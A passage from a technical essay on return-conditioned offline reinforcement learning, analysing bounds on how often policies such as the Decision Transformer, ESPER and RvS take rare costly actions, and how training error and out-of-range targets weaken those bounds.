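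This works because penalties of this kind add up over steps. The expected total depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, so it is enough to limit those frequencies rather than the probability of every path. The assumption is restrictive, though, because a harm that depends on the past is covered only if the designer put the relevant part of the past into the state. In the two-step game, if the state records only whether the agent has won yet, the conditioned policy gambles at the second step without having won about eight times as often as the demonstrators, which is within the limit. If the state also records a loss, the policy gambles after a loss 54 times as often as they do.

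### Worlds that are almost deterministic

Chance is sometimes small enough to tolerate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a bound for this case. It concerns the return the policy earns, which they compare with the return it was asked for. Their theorem has three assumptions:

- From every starting situation, the demonstrators' return equals the target with probability at least α.
- At every step, the reward and next state match a fixed deterministic rule except with probability at most ε.
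- The target falls by exactly the reward collected.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps. Then the target exceeds the expected return of the perfectly trained policy by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

The proof uses the telescoping product and bounds the terms that do not cancel. In the deterministic version of the environment, each step adds at most ε(1/α + 1) to the probability of action sequences that miss the target, and a miss reduces the return by at most H. Over H steps, this gives a loss of at most ε(1/α + 1)H². Disturbances during the episode have total probability at most εH and also reduce the return by at most H, so they add at most εH².

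With H = 10, α = 5% and ε = 0.1%, the shortfall is at most 2.2 out of a possible return of 10. With H = 100, the bound is 220, which is uninformative because the maximum return is 100. The theorem is useful only for short episodes or nearly deterministic environments. A similar theorem covers policies conditioned on reaching a return threshold, with a bound of the same form in which α is the probability of a return at or above the threshold.

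By the same derivation, the hidden cost is at most roughly the base cost divided by α, plus Hε(1/α + 1) times the worst possible cost. In the ten-step case, the second term is 21% of the worst possible cost. If the worst possible cost is 1,000 units and the base cost is 1, the first term is 20 units and the second is 210. A 0.1% chance of surprise per step can therefore account for most of the limit.

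Three single-step examples in the paper show that the ε/α part of the theorem can't be improved by more than a constant factor. In the first, the only action gives a reward of 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Conditioning on a return of 1 can't change the behaviour, so the policy's expected return is ε, which is 1 − ε less than requested. In the second, the demonstrators choose equally often between a safe action that always gives 1 − ε and a risky one that gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the risky action, because the safe one never gave exactly 1.

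A better target would fix the second example, but no target would fix the third. There the demonstrators take a good action with probability ε and a bad action otherwise. The good action pays 1 with probability 1 − ε, and the bad action pays 1 with probability ε. Each action therefore produces a success with probability ε(1 − ε), so half of the successes come from the bad action. Conditioned on a return of 1, the only return in the data besides 0, the policy takes each action half the time and earns 1/2 on average, whereas always taking the good action would earn 1 − ε.

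None of the three examples breaks the 1/p bound. In the third example, with ε = 1%, the good action becomes 50 times as likely, just under the bound of 50.5. Luck within a single step lowers the return, but a likelihood ratio can exceed 1/p only if luck is followed by a further choice.

A later theorem by Bai, Chen and colleagues, in *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separates the coverage of the best achievable return from the coverage of the return the policy is conditioned on. It still assumes a nearly deterministic environment, so it doesn't apply to conveyors that break half the time.

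### Conditioning on what luck cannot change

The brackets in the product can also equal 1 in a random environment, if the condition is independent of the chance events. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built a method on this idea. They start from a game with three actions, each of which the demonstrators take a third of the time. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 takes this losing gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. No amount of data fixes this, because filtering for returns of 1 discards every game in which the gamble lost.

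Their condition concerns a statistic I(τ), any label computed from a whole episode τ. Given the history and the latest action, the label must carry no information about the next state:

P(s_{t+1}|h_t, a_t, I = z) = P(s_{t+1}|h_t, a_t).

By Bayes' rule, this holds exactly when the next state doesn't change the probability of the label. If E is the event I = z, then P(E|h_{t+1}) = P(E|h_t, a_t), every bracket equals 1, and the product telescopes to at most 1/p, as in a deterministic world. The value of p is the share of logged episodes with label z, recomputed for the new labels.

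Paster and colleagues state a theorem that a perfectly conditioned policy reaches z every time if and only if this independence holds. The "if" half follows from the cancellation, but the "only if" half is too strong. In the warehouse with the unreliable conveyor, the conditioned policy reaches the target on every shift, even though a breakdown is very informative about whether a logged shift succeeded. This matters for safety because a policy that reliably does what it was asked can still exceed the 1/p limit by a factor of thousands.

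The independence must hold given the entire history, and the policy must condition on that history. An earlier draft of the paper required independence only given the latest state and action, but Yang and colleagues found a counterexample.

In the two-step game, the label could be the first move. Episodes that begin with a gamble make up 10% of the log and succeed 52.5% of the time. A policy conditioned on that label always gambles first and then plays as the demonstrators did, so "gamble, lose, gamble" has probability 5%. That is ten times the demonstrators' rate, which is exactly 1/p with p = 10%. A finer label, equally legitimate, could record both moves and select the 1% of episodes with two gambles. These succeed 75% of the time, but the limit rises to 100 times the demonstrators' rate.

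Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, learns the labels. One network sorts episodes into clusters and is rewarded for clusters that help predict the demonstrators' actions. A second network learns to predict the next state from the cluster, and the first is penalised when the second succeeds. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with an estimate of its cluster's average return and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these averages. In a fully deterministic environment, each episode can form its own cluster without penalty, and the method reduces to conditioning on return.

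The ESPER experiments used the gambling game and two harder games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that 20% of the time it fails to block the rightmost column. Half the data comes from a near-perfect player, and half from one that only drops pieces on the right, relying on the opponent not to block. The third game is a version of the sliding puzzle 2048 that ends with a reward of 1 when the player makes a 128 tile. The experiments also tested conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates how good each action is instead of imitating the players in the data. The scores are the best average returns each method reached, over three training runs, and the maximum is 1.

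| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (see below) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for the Decision Transformer is doubtful. The paper's summary of results gives 0.8, but its text says that the return-conditioned agent never scored above 0.2, which is a 60% win rate, and that a simpler network conditioned on return scored 0.24. ESPER scored higher than either of the Decision Transformer's figures. On their project page, Paster and colleagues explain that the agent fails because it sometimes acts on the wrong assumption that its opponent will make the mistake.

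In 2048, training on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not change the return-conditioned agent's performance, while ESPER's results moved closer to its targets. The theory predicts that more data won't help the return-conditioned agent, because the problem is in the distribution it learns to copy. On simulated robots, which are deterministic, ESPER and the Decision Transformer scored about the same on most tasks, and each was clearly ahead on some.

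These experiments measured return, but not how much more often the agents took rare actions. The 1/p bound requires exact independence, which ESPER only approximates. Its clustering depends on a network that predicts the next state reasonably well. If the network is poor, a label can carry information about luck that the training doesn't detect. Paster and colleagues also found that the adversarial training is sensitive to its settings, and that in practice they could use a next-state predictor that sees only the latest state. Small errors compound over a long episode. If luck raised each bracket to 1.05, 50 steps would multiply the likelihood ratio by about 11.

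## How training error on rare returns breaks the bound

A trained policy only approximates the conditional distribution that the proofs assume, and it has the fewest examples of the high returns that people are most likely to request. Errors at those returns can make a rare action's likelihood ratio far exceed the 1/p bound even when the training loss is very low. This is clearest in single-decision problems, where exact conditioning always satisfies the bound, so any violation must come from training.

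### Two ratios

Write π̂(a|s,z) for the probability that the trained policy takes action a in situation s when its target is z. Let p be the share of logged episodes with label z among those that passed through s. Now draw targets as often as their labels occur in the data, and average the policy's behaviour over them:

π̄(a|s) = Σ_z P(z|s) · π̂(a|s,z).

This is the target-averaged policy. The sum contains the term p · π̂(a|s,z), and none of its other terms is negative, so

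π̂(a|s,z) ≤ π̄(a|s) / p.

The inequality assumes nothing about training and would hold for a network with random weights. If training were exact, π̄ would equal β, because averaging the demonstrators' behaviour over all the returns they earned gives back their ordinary behaviour. The inequality would then be the familiar 1/p bound. In general, the likelihood ratio has two factors:

π̂(a|s,z) / β(a|s) = [π̂(a|s,z) / π̄(a|s)] × [π̄(a|s) / β(a|s)].

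The trained policy's likelihood ratio to its own average can't exceed 1/p for any target in the data. Targets absent from the data have no such limit. Training error makes the trained policy's average differ from the demonstrators' policy.

Suppose a model trained on the warehouse log takes the shortcut on 3% of shifts when the target is success and on 0.05% when the target is failure. Its target-averaged rate is 5% × 3% + 95% × 0.05% = 0.1975%, about twice the operators' 0.1%. The model's rate with the success target is about 15 times its own average, which is within the limit of 20, but 30 times the operators' rate, which exceeds it.

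### Auditing with the data's own targets

A designer can use the inequality to test the policy regardless of how well the model learned. The designer runs the policy in a simulator or under supervision, draws a target for each run from the logged frequencies, measures the average harm and divides it by p. In the example, the average harm is 1.975 units per shift, so the test gives a limit of 39.5 units for the success target, compared with a true figure of 30.

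The audit also works for whole episodes. If the designer draws the target once, at the start, then any episode is at most 1/p times as likely under a given target as across the whole audit, however much chance affects the episode. In the two-step gamble, a perfectly trained policy incurred 269 units of hidden cost, although the demonstrators' base cost suggested a limit of 51. The same policy averages 27.5 units over success and failure targets, and dividing by p = 9.75% gives a valid limit of 282. The average is already 5.5 times the demonstrators' cost because an agent that keeps its target after a loss behaves differently from the demonstrators. If starting situations vary, the designer should draw the target independently of the start, and p is then the label's share of the whole log.

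A designer who will use only one target should test that target directly. About 3,000 runs without harm are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of harm at that target is below 0.1%. When p is 5%, the audit would need about 60,000 harmless runs to show the same, because most of its runs use other targets. But one set of audit runs covers every target at once, each with its own p, which matters when users choose the target after release.

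A little evidence suggests that policies behave as expected when their targets come from the data. *Generative Actor-Critic*, an anonymous 2025 conference submission, describes an agent that learns a joint model of episodes and returns. The agent's returns generally match targets drawn from the data's distribution, but not when the designers add a small increment to each target to encourage exploration. This evidence covers only returns, and a policy can match its target return on average while taking some rare action much too often.

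The audit covers only situations that the demonstrators visited, because the log contains no frequencies to draw targets from in other situations. Thousands of harmless runs in warehouses like the logged ones therefore provide no evidence about how the policy will behave in a warehouse with a new layout.

### What the training loss penalises

The training loss is an average over the whole log. Its excess, L, is the amount by which it exceeds the lowest value any model could reach:

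L = average over logged situations and returns of KL(P(·|s,g) ‖ π̂(·|s,g)).

A slice containing a fraction p of the data has weight p in this average. If successful episodes make up 5% of the data and the model fits everything else perfectly, an average excess of 0.0001 nats means an excess of 0.002 nats on those episodes.

Suppose the model puts probability δ on an action that never occurs in the successful slice and scales down every other probability there by 1 − δ. The log loss on each logged action in the slice rises by −log(1 − δ), which is about δ, so an excess loss of 0.002 nats could come from δ = 0.2%, or 2,000 in a million. If the demonstrators take the action once in a million times, exact conditioning allows at most 20 in a million. The trained policy therefore exceeds the limit 100-fold and takes the action 2,000 times as often as the demonstrators did. Conditioning accounts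 for a factor of 20, and the mismatch between the target-averaged policy and the demonstrators accounts for the remaining factor of 100.

*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026), a paper on asynchronous reinforcement learning, gives a formula that shows why the loss penalizes large relative errors on rare actions so little. If w is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of w − 1 − log w under the old distribution, so an action with old probability q contributes q(w − 1 − log w). For large w, this is close to qw, the action's new probability. The loss therefore depends mostly on how much probability the model has misplaced, and very little on how rare the action used to be. Raising an action from 5% to 50% contributes about 0.33 nats, while the same tenfold increase from one in a million to one in 100,000 contributes about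 0.000007.

The table gives the highest probability a single action could have under the success target when p = 5% and the average excess loss is 0.0001 nats. The values are for the case where the demonstrators took the action only in successful episodes, which makes the exact limit attainable, and where all the excess loss comes from that action.

| Demonstrators' rate | Exact 1/p limit | Probability the loss permits | Times over the limit |
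|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 3.0% | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.63% | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.27% | 14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.21% | 105 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000002% | 0.20% | 100,000 |

For behaviour as common as the warehouse shortcut, a well-trained model can't stray far, and hidden cost rises from 20 units to about 30. Training error matters more for behaviour the demonstrators almost never showed, which probably includes the worst things a system could do. To keep a one-in-a-million action within twice its limit, the average excess loss would have to be below about 0.0000003 nats. Rarer actions would need an even smaller loss, so no single loss threshold is safe for every action.

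An average loss of L still guarantees that the divergence between the demonstrators and the target-averaged policy is at most L, since averaging over targets can't increase the divergence. This is weaker than a limit on the likelihood ratio, because rare actions can still have large ratios.

Developers can't observe an excess of 0.0001 nats. They see only the total loss, and an unknown share of it, usually most, comes from the demonstrators' own unpredictability. If the loss varies by about 1 nat from step to step, an average over 100,000 independent steps has a standard error of about 0.003 nats, roughly 30 times the excess.

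A better learning algorithm would not remove the problem, because the log contains too little information. In a log of 100,000 shifts with 5,000 successes, a one-in-a-million action has probably never occurred. If it is absent from all 5,000 successes, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate among successes is below 0.06%, which is 30 times the exact limit of 0.002%. Reaching that limit from counts alone would take 150,000 successes, or 3 million shifts. A tighter estimate has to come from assumptions built into the model, such as a tendency to treat the action like similar actions that are also rare. Networks that choose from a finite list usually end in a softmax function, which gives every action some positive probability, so the question is how small that probability gets.

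### Giving rare returns more weight

One remedy is to give the rare high-return episodes more weight in training. Bai and colleagues attribute the poor performance of return-conditioned policies at high targets to this imbalance in the data. They add a loss term that pulls the policy towards the behaviour in a chosen set of expert episodes. For a Gaussian policy with fixed variance, they show that this is equivalent to multiplying the weight of those episodes by 1 + α, where α is a hyperparameter.

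With α = 9 and p = 5%, the successful slice would make up 34% of the weighted loss instead of 5%. The same average excess of 0.0001 nats would then allow a probability of only 0.03% on the one-in-a-million action, which is seven times less than before but about 15 times the limit. Weighting by return alone changes neither the ideal conditional distribution nor the p in the bound.

In an ablation on three simulated robots, Bai and colleagues' rebalanced model averaged 104.0 on the usual normalised scale, compared with 100.6 for the plain Decision Transformer. Duplicating the expert episodes gave 103.7. The improvement can't be attributed to rebalancing alone, because both modified models also replaced the Decision Transformer's deterministic output with a random one. The experiments did not measure how often the policies took rare actions.

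Training only on the successful episodes is the extreme version of this idea, because the whole loss then comes from the episodes that matter. An excess of 0.0001 nats would permit a probability of about 0.01% on the one-in-a-million action, five times the limit. But the model would learn from 5,000 shifts instead of 100,000. In simple statistical models, excess loss is inversely proportional to the amount of data, so it would be about 20 times higher and the advantage would disappear. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make a similar comparison for returns. They expect the conditional model to do better when low-return episodes contain useful information about how to act, though it must also learn a harder function, which may need a larger model.

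### From loss to return, and to hidden cost

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved a theorem that limits the return a policy loses through training error. It compares the trained policy π̂_f with the ideal policy π_f that unlimited data would teach, when both use the same targets. The theorem has two assumptions:

- The ideal policy is at most C times as likely as the demonstrators to be in any given situation.
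- In every situation, the demonstrators earn the target return with probability at least α.

Then, for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the trained policy's expected return falls short of the ideal policy's by at most

(C/α) · H² · √(2L).

Here α is the return coverage, and it must hold in every situation, not only at the start of an episode. In the warehouse with the unreliable conveyor, 1/α is 10,000 because of the shifts when the conveyor breaks.

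The proof begins with the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in one situation, summed over the actions. A difference at one step changes which situations the agent meets later. Over H steps, these changes can add up to H times the average difference. Each of the H rewards is at most 1, so the returns can differ by H² times the average difference. This average is over situations the ideal policy visits and uses only the requested target. Switching to the demonstrators' situations adds a factor of C, and averaging over all the targets in the data adds a factor of 1/α. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the resulting average by √(2L).

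With C = 2, α = 5%, H = 10 and L = 0.0001, the bound on the lost return is 40 × 100 × 0.0141, or about 57. The largest possible return is 10, so the theorem gives no information here, even though most practitioners would consider this loss very good. The bound becomes informative only when L is below about 0.000003.

The bound is looser than it needs to be. Applying Pinsker's inequality first, to the requested target alone, and changing the average afterwards puts C/α inside the square root:

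H² · √(2CL/α).

With the same numbers, this gives 8.9, which is still almost the entire return. The improvement comes from the order of the steps, under the same assumptions.

The theorem is about return, but the only fact about rewards that its appendix proof uses is that each lies between 0 and 1. The proof doesn't use the fact that the target is the sum of the rewards. The argument therefore also applies to a hidden cost of at most c_max per step, as long as the state includes whatever the cost depends on. The trained policy's expected hidden cost then differs from the ideal policy's by at most c_max times the same expression, even if the log doesn't record the cost.

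For the warehouse, H = 1, C = 1, α = 5% and c_max = 1,000. With L = 0.0001, the theorem limits the extra hidden cost to 283 units, and the reordered version limits it to 63. An error on the shortcut alone could add at most about 10 units. All three are absolute amounts on top of the 20 units that exact conditioning allows. They don't limit the ratio to the base cost, so they offer little assurance when the harm is so rare that the base cost is tiny.

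### Why the cost needs a ceiling

If the cost has no ceiling, no formula that depends only on the training loss, p and the base cost can bound the expected hidden cost. For example, the cost in Taylor's optimality proof is 1/q for one action of probability q and zero for all others. If the model puts 0.2% on that action, the expected hidden cost is 0.002/q. That is 2,000 units when q is one in a million and 2 million units when q is one in a billion, though the training loss is almost the same.

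If costs have no upper limit, a guarantee would have to limit the variance of the likelihood ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the policy's expected cost exceeds the base cost by at most the square root of the product of this variance and the variance of the cost under the demonstrators. *RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, states in a lemma that the variance of the ratio equals the chi-squared divergence, and notes that it can become extremely large when two policies differ.

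For a single decision, exact conditioning keeps the variance of the likelihood ratio at or below 1/p − 1, which is 19 when p = 5%. Training error removes this limit. If the trained policy wrongly gives probability δ to an action that had probability q under the old policy, this adds about δ²/q to the variance. With δ = 0.2%, that is 4 when q is one in a million and 4,000 when q is one in a billion. In the one-in-a-million case, the variance stays small even though the ratio is about 2,000, which is 100 times its limit of 1/p = 20. A small variance therefore doesn't guarantee that the ratio is within the 1/p bound.

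### How much data a high target takes

Brandfonbrener and colleagues turned their theorem into a statement about the size N of the dataset. They assume a finite set Π of candidate models, one of which comes within ε of the ideal loss, and they assume that no two log-probabilities any model assigns differ by more than c. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ (a failure probability here), the lost return is at most a constant times

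(C/α) · H² · [√c · (log(|Π|/δ)/N)^(1/4) + √ε].

The first term shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as much. The exponent is so small because the learner minimises a divergence, while the return depends on differences in probability, and Pinsker's inequality bounds those differences in terms of the square root of the divergence.

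The assumption about c limits how unlikely the model can make any action, which matters for safety. If c = 5, every action must be at least e^−5, or 0.7%, as likely as the most likely action. The model then can't satisfy the 1/p bound for a one-in-a-million action, however much data it has. To bring an action's probability down to 0.002% when another action is nearly certain, c must be about 11 or more. Raising c this far weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the guarantee depends on the square root of c.

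The slow rate may be an artefact of the proof. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say it isn't clear whether the dependence on N is tight. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* gives a bound for an improved method with the same fourth root, H² factor and division by return coverage, and attributes the rate to a limitation of its analysis. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) assume a nearly deterministic world, coverage of the target, and a model regular enough for standard large-sample statistics. Under these assumptions, they found that the error shrinks as H²/√n with n logged episodes, so halving it takes only four times as much data.

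The division by α is harder to fix. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which it makes the amount of data needed grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The environment is deterministic, and the first choice leads to one of two places. The right action earns a reward of 1 per step in the better place and 0.5 in the worse one. The demonstrators take the right action only 10% of the time in the better place, and 50% of the time in the worse one.

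A return of 3 requires three correct actions in the better place, with probability of the order of 0.1³, or six in the worse place, with probability of the order of 0.5⁶. It is therefore about 16 times as likely after the worse choice, so conditioning on it favours that choice. The same holds for every whole-number return from 1 up to H/2. Only a return above H/2 identifies the better choice, because returns in the worse place can't exceed H/2. Demonstrators earn such a return in at most one episode in 10^(H/2), which is one in 10 billion when H = 20.

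Methods based on dynamic programming, which estimate the value of each action from single transitions, avoid this because they only need each transition to appear somewhere in the data, whereas return conditioning needs the data to contain a complete successful episode. The example is discouraging for safety because a target high enough to improve the policy has a p of 10^−10. The 1/p bound would be useless even with exact training, and any realistic log would contain no examples of the target.

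Brandfonbrener and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of a point moving on a plane towards a goal region in the centre. Each log had 100 random walks of 400 steps, drifting towards the top right. They varied the reward but not the demonstrators' behaviour. Return-conditioned policies did well when the reward faded gradually with distance from the goal, but struggled when there was a reward only inside the goal. When a ring of negative reward surrounded the goal, walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so almost none had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to get a positive return.

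High returns are not always rare. In a robot-hand dataset of only 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations, high-scoring examples made up a large share of the data, and return-conditioned policies outperformed several alternatives.

### What experiments have measured

Wachi and colleagues tested most closely whether a trained policy keeps a cost at its target. They used the constrained Decision Transformer, which takes one target for reward and another for a safety cost recorded in the data. Some policies exceeded the requested cost, some were needlessly cautious, and some did both at different targets. Their theorem predicts errors of this kind because the leading error term is a smooth random function of the target that is as likely to be positive as negative.

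On nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20, the constrained Decision Transformer stayed within the limit on seven. It slightly exceeded the limit on one and incurred a cost of about 45, or 2.23 times the limit, on the other. The researchers had requested the highest reward in the data together with a cost of 20, a combination that may be very rare in the data. The policy was also given the safety cost of every training episode. A hidden cost provides no training signal of its own, so there is less reason to expect it to stay in range.

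The same paper's remedy is to test targets directly. The researchers keep the trained network fixed and search for good targets through trial runs, starting from one they know to be safe and moving only to targets whose predicted cost is below the limit with high confidence. The search assumes that nearby targets have similar costs. With it, the same kind of policy stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, so the earlier failures came at least partly from the choice of target. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe runs may still occur. The method could also control a harm missing from the log if testers can measure it during the trials.

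No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the likelihood ratios of a trained return-conditioned policy, either against its demonstrators or against its own target average. The closest work is *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robot policies trained by reinforcement learning on visual rewards. It measures how far each final policy moved from the initial one. Both policies make each decision through a chain of five random steps with the same spread, so the divergence depends only on the distance between the two networks' predicted means. Several policies ended about equally far from the initial one but had different outcomes, and the paper concludes that distance doesn't explain the differences.

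This kind of measurement needs a starting policy whose probabilities researchers can compute. Return-conditioned policies have no such reference, because the demonstrators' probabilities are known only through the log. The target-averaged policy could serve as one, since the model supplies all the action probabilities and researchers would also need only the frequency of each target. For reasonably common actions, they could compare this policy's rates with logged frequencies and find a mismatch like the doubled shortcut rate without running the robot. For one-in-a-million actions, the log has no frequency to compare with, so only trials or outside knowledge of the harm can help.

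## Targets beyond the data and targets the policy ignores

The 1/p bound needs a target that some demonstrators reached. If no operator in the log moved 150 parcels, the event "150 parcels" has p = 0, so 1/p is undefined and the reweighting formula divides zero by zero. The training loss also has no term for this target, so two networks can have the same loss and behave very differently when someone requests 150. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls this a request to extrapolate, which the training objective does not constrain.

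In the warehouse, suppose again that only the shortcut shifts moved 110 parcels or more, and that the best of them moved 130. If a network treats a target of 150 like the nearest returns in its data, it takes the shortcut on every shift, at an expected hidden cost of 1,000 units. If it falls back on the operators' average behaviour, the expected hidden cost is 1 unit. It could also do something that no operator did, in which case the base cost puts no limit on the hidden cost.

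A target can also start inside the data and leave it during the episode, because the agent subtracts rewards as it earns them. If the target is 100 parcels and the robot has moved only 20 with an hour left, the remaining target is 80, which perhaps no operator ever managed in an hour. Exceeding the target has a similar effect, because the remaining target becomes negative. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, trained a Decision Transformer on a log from a simulated four-legged robot. At every target they tried, the remaining target fell far below zero during the episode. In the log, the return-to-go is close to zero near the end of an episode, so the network was by then acting on inputs unlike its training data.

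### The Decision Transformer's high targets

In the Decision Transformer's first experiments, Chen and colleagues set the target return on Atari to about one or five times the best return in the dataset, depending on the game. The table compares the resulting game scores with those of an imitation policy that received no target.

| Game | Target | Multiple of best logged return | Decision Transformer | Imitator without a target |
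|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 90 | 1 | 76.9 | 40.9 |
| Pong | 20 | 1 | 17.1 | 9.7 |
| Qbert | 2,500 | 5 | 2,215.8 | 2,464.1 |
| Seaquest | 1,450 | 5 | 1,129.3 | 968.6 |

The Decision Transformer did much better than the imitator when the target was near the best logged return. With targets five times that return, it did slightly better on Seaquest and no better on Qbert, but scores varied too much between training runs for either difference to mean much.

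Chen and colleagues also varied the target over a wide range and plotted the return the agent achieved. Target and achieved return were highly correlated on every task, and they matched almost perfectly on Pong and on the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, the researchers also gave the agent targets above the best logged return, and they take the result as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

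The Seaquest result is weak evidence for this. The target of 1,450 was five times the best logged return, which puts that return at about 290, yet the imitator, which had no target, averaged 969. On Qbert the implied best return is 500 and the imitator averaged 2,464. An imitator should not average several times the best episode it copies, so the logged returns are probably on a different scale from the game scores. Atari researchers often cap each reward at 1 during training, which would explain the gap. If so, a score above the logged maximum doesn't show that the target produced it.

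For the robots, Chen and colleagues based the targets on expert performance, except on HalfCheetah, where half of that worked better because the data contained lower returns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains why it is hard to choose a target by hand. If the target is too low, the agent may imitate mediocre episodes, and if it is too high, it may fall outside the data.

### Why conditioning fails out of range

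In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared how the Decision Transformer and RvS respond to targets beyond the data. RvS, a small network from Emmons and colleagues, takes as its target the average reward requested per remaining step. As the target rises, the typical achieved return follows it up to about the best return in the data and then drops sharply.

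Part of the cause is the data. On a simulated two-legged walker, RvS stayed reliable at high targets when the log came from a medium-skill policy or a mixture of medium and expert policies. It failed when the log was the training history of an agent that had only reached medium skill, which contained mostly low-return episodes and few good ones.

The other part is the network's architecture. The Decision Transformer did not collapse on any of the three walker logs. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that this was because its attention layers, which weight the input tokens by relevance, can give an out-of-range return token almost no weight and still predict actions well. RvS mixes the state and the target from its first layer, so it can't ignore the target. Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea by combining each state and its return into a single token in the Decision Transformer. The altered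 model's performance tracked the target closely and degraded quickly once the target left the range of the data. The original model therefore seems to be reliable because it ignores the target.

### Weighting and conservatism

Their remedy, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning, has two components. One is trajectory weighting, which makes good episodes more common in training. The trainer sorts episodes into 20 bins by return and draws from bin b with probability proportional to

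[f_b / (f_b + λ)] · exp(−(r_max − r_b)/κ),

where f_b is the bin's share of the episodes, r_b its average return and r_max the best return in the log. The exponential favours bins near the top, and κ is the gap between the best return and the 90th percentile. The fraction limits how often very rare bins appear. With λ = 0.01, a bin with 0.1% of the episodes gets about a tenth of the weight of an equally high-scoring bin with 20%. Each episode in the rare bin still appears about 19 times as often as one in the common bin.

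The other component, the conservative regularizer, adds examples with targets above the data. It takes episodes whose return is above the 95th percentile and raises their labels by a random amount, so that the initial label is at least the best return in the log. A squared-error loss then penalizes the network if its action under the raised label differs from the logged action. A target far above the data should therefore produce behaviour like that of the top 5% of episodes.

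This gives an out-of-range request a definite meaning. If the network learned it exactly, a target beyond the data would mean "in the top 5%", with p = 5% and a limit of 20 on any likelihood ratio. This reading has two gaps. Training with squared error can still produce an averaged action outside the data, and trajectory weighting favours the very best episodes within the top 5%, so the worst-case ratio could exceed 20. In the robot experiments, the raised initial label was also at most about 3,500 above the best logged return, and the penalty does not constrain anything beyond that.

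The choice of percentile has a similar effect to the choice of p. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the penalty to all episodes or to the top half, the network performed poorly on the walker's training-history log because it learned to produce mediocre behaviour when given high targets. The 95th and 99th percentiles both worked well on all three logs.

With expert-level targets on nine robot logs, the full method raised RvS's average score from 64.6 to 76.5 (18%) and the Decision Transformer's from 66.7 to 71.9 (8%). More than 60% of the RvS gain came from two HalfCheetah logs, where plain RvS scored 16.2 and −0.4 and the full method scored 42.2 and 40.4. A random policy scores about 0 on this scale. The main benefit was therefore preventing a collapse in performance. Weighting alone did not prevent it, since performance still dropped soon after the target passed the best logged return.

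On four Atari games, the method raised RvS's average from 50.6 to 87.1, still below the Decision Transformer's 97.9. Nguyen and colleagues note that their agent scored far above the best logged return on Qbert and Seaquest, and conclude that conservatism doesn't rule out extrapolation. The plain imitator also scored far above the best logged return on both games, so the comparison has the same problem of scale as before.

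A simpler remedy is to replace any target above the data with a fixed value near the best logged return. Nguyen and colleagues found that no single value was best for RvS. The best value was 0.8 times the best return on one walker log and the best return itself on the other two. They also object that a fixed target prevents the policy from going beyond the data. That restriction is useful for limiting hidden cost, but the best logged return is a poor cap. Perhaps only one episode in 100,000 reached it, which would make the limit, 1/p, equal to 100,000. Capping the target at a return that 5% of episodes reached would keep the limit at 20.

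### Measuring achieved against requested returns

Recent measurements of how closely achieved returns match requested ones are less favourable to the Decision Transformer than the 2021 plots. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) raised the target from the lowest to the highest reference return of each robot task in increments of 100 and ran 30 episodes per target. Averaged over nine logs, the Decision Transformer's root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved scores was 21.39 points on the normalised scale.

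A useful comparison is the error of a policy that ignores its target. If the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the policy always scores c, its error is √(833 + (c − 50)²). The table sets c to the Decision Transformer's usual score at a high target.

| Log | Score at a high target | Error if the target had no effect | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.6 | 29.8 | 29.2 |
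| HalfCheetah, training history | 36.6 | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| Walker, medium | 74.0 | 37.5 | 30.7 |
| Hopper, medium | 67.6 | 33.8 | 16.1 |
| Hopper, training history | 82.7 | 43.6 | 11.4 |

The target clearly worked on Hopper. On HalfCheetah it made almost no difference, which agrees with Yang and Zhang's description of the plots. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect match that Chen and colleagues reported there, unless the two sweeps covered different ranges. Part of the error also comes from the data, because one policy of medium skill produced the whole medium log, so most targets in the sweep probably lie outside its range of returns.

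Yang and Zhang train a second network, a Q-function, to estimate the expected return after each action. During training, they randomly shift the target up or down and penalise the policy if a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value, or the reverse. This reduced the average error to 9.01, and the error on the medium HalfCheetah log from 29.2 to 12.4. Two earlier methods had average errors of 34.2 and 32.8, worse than the plain Decision Transformer, because they train the policy towards high-value actions whatever the target is.

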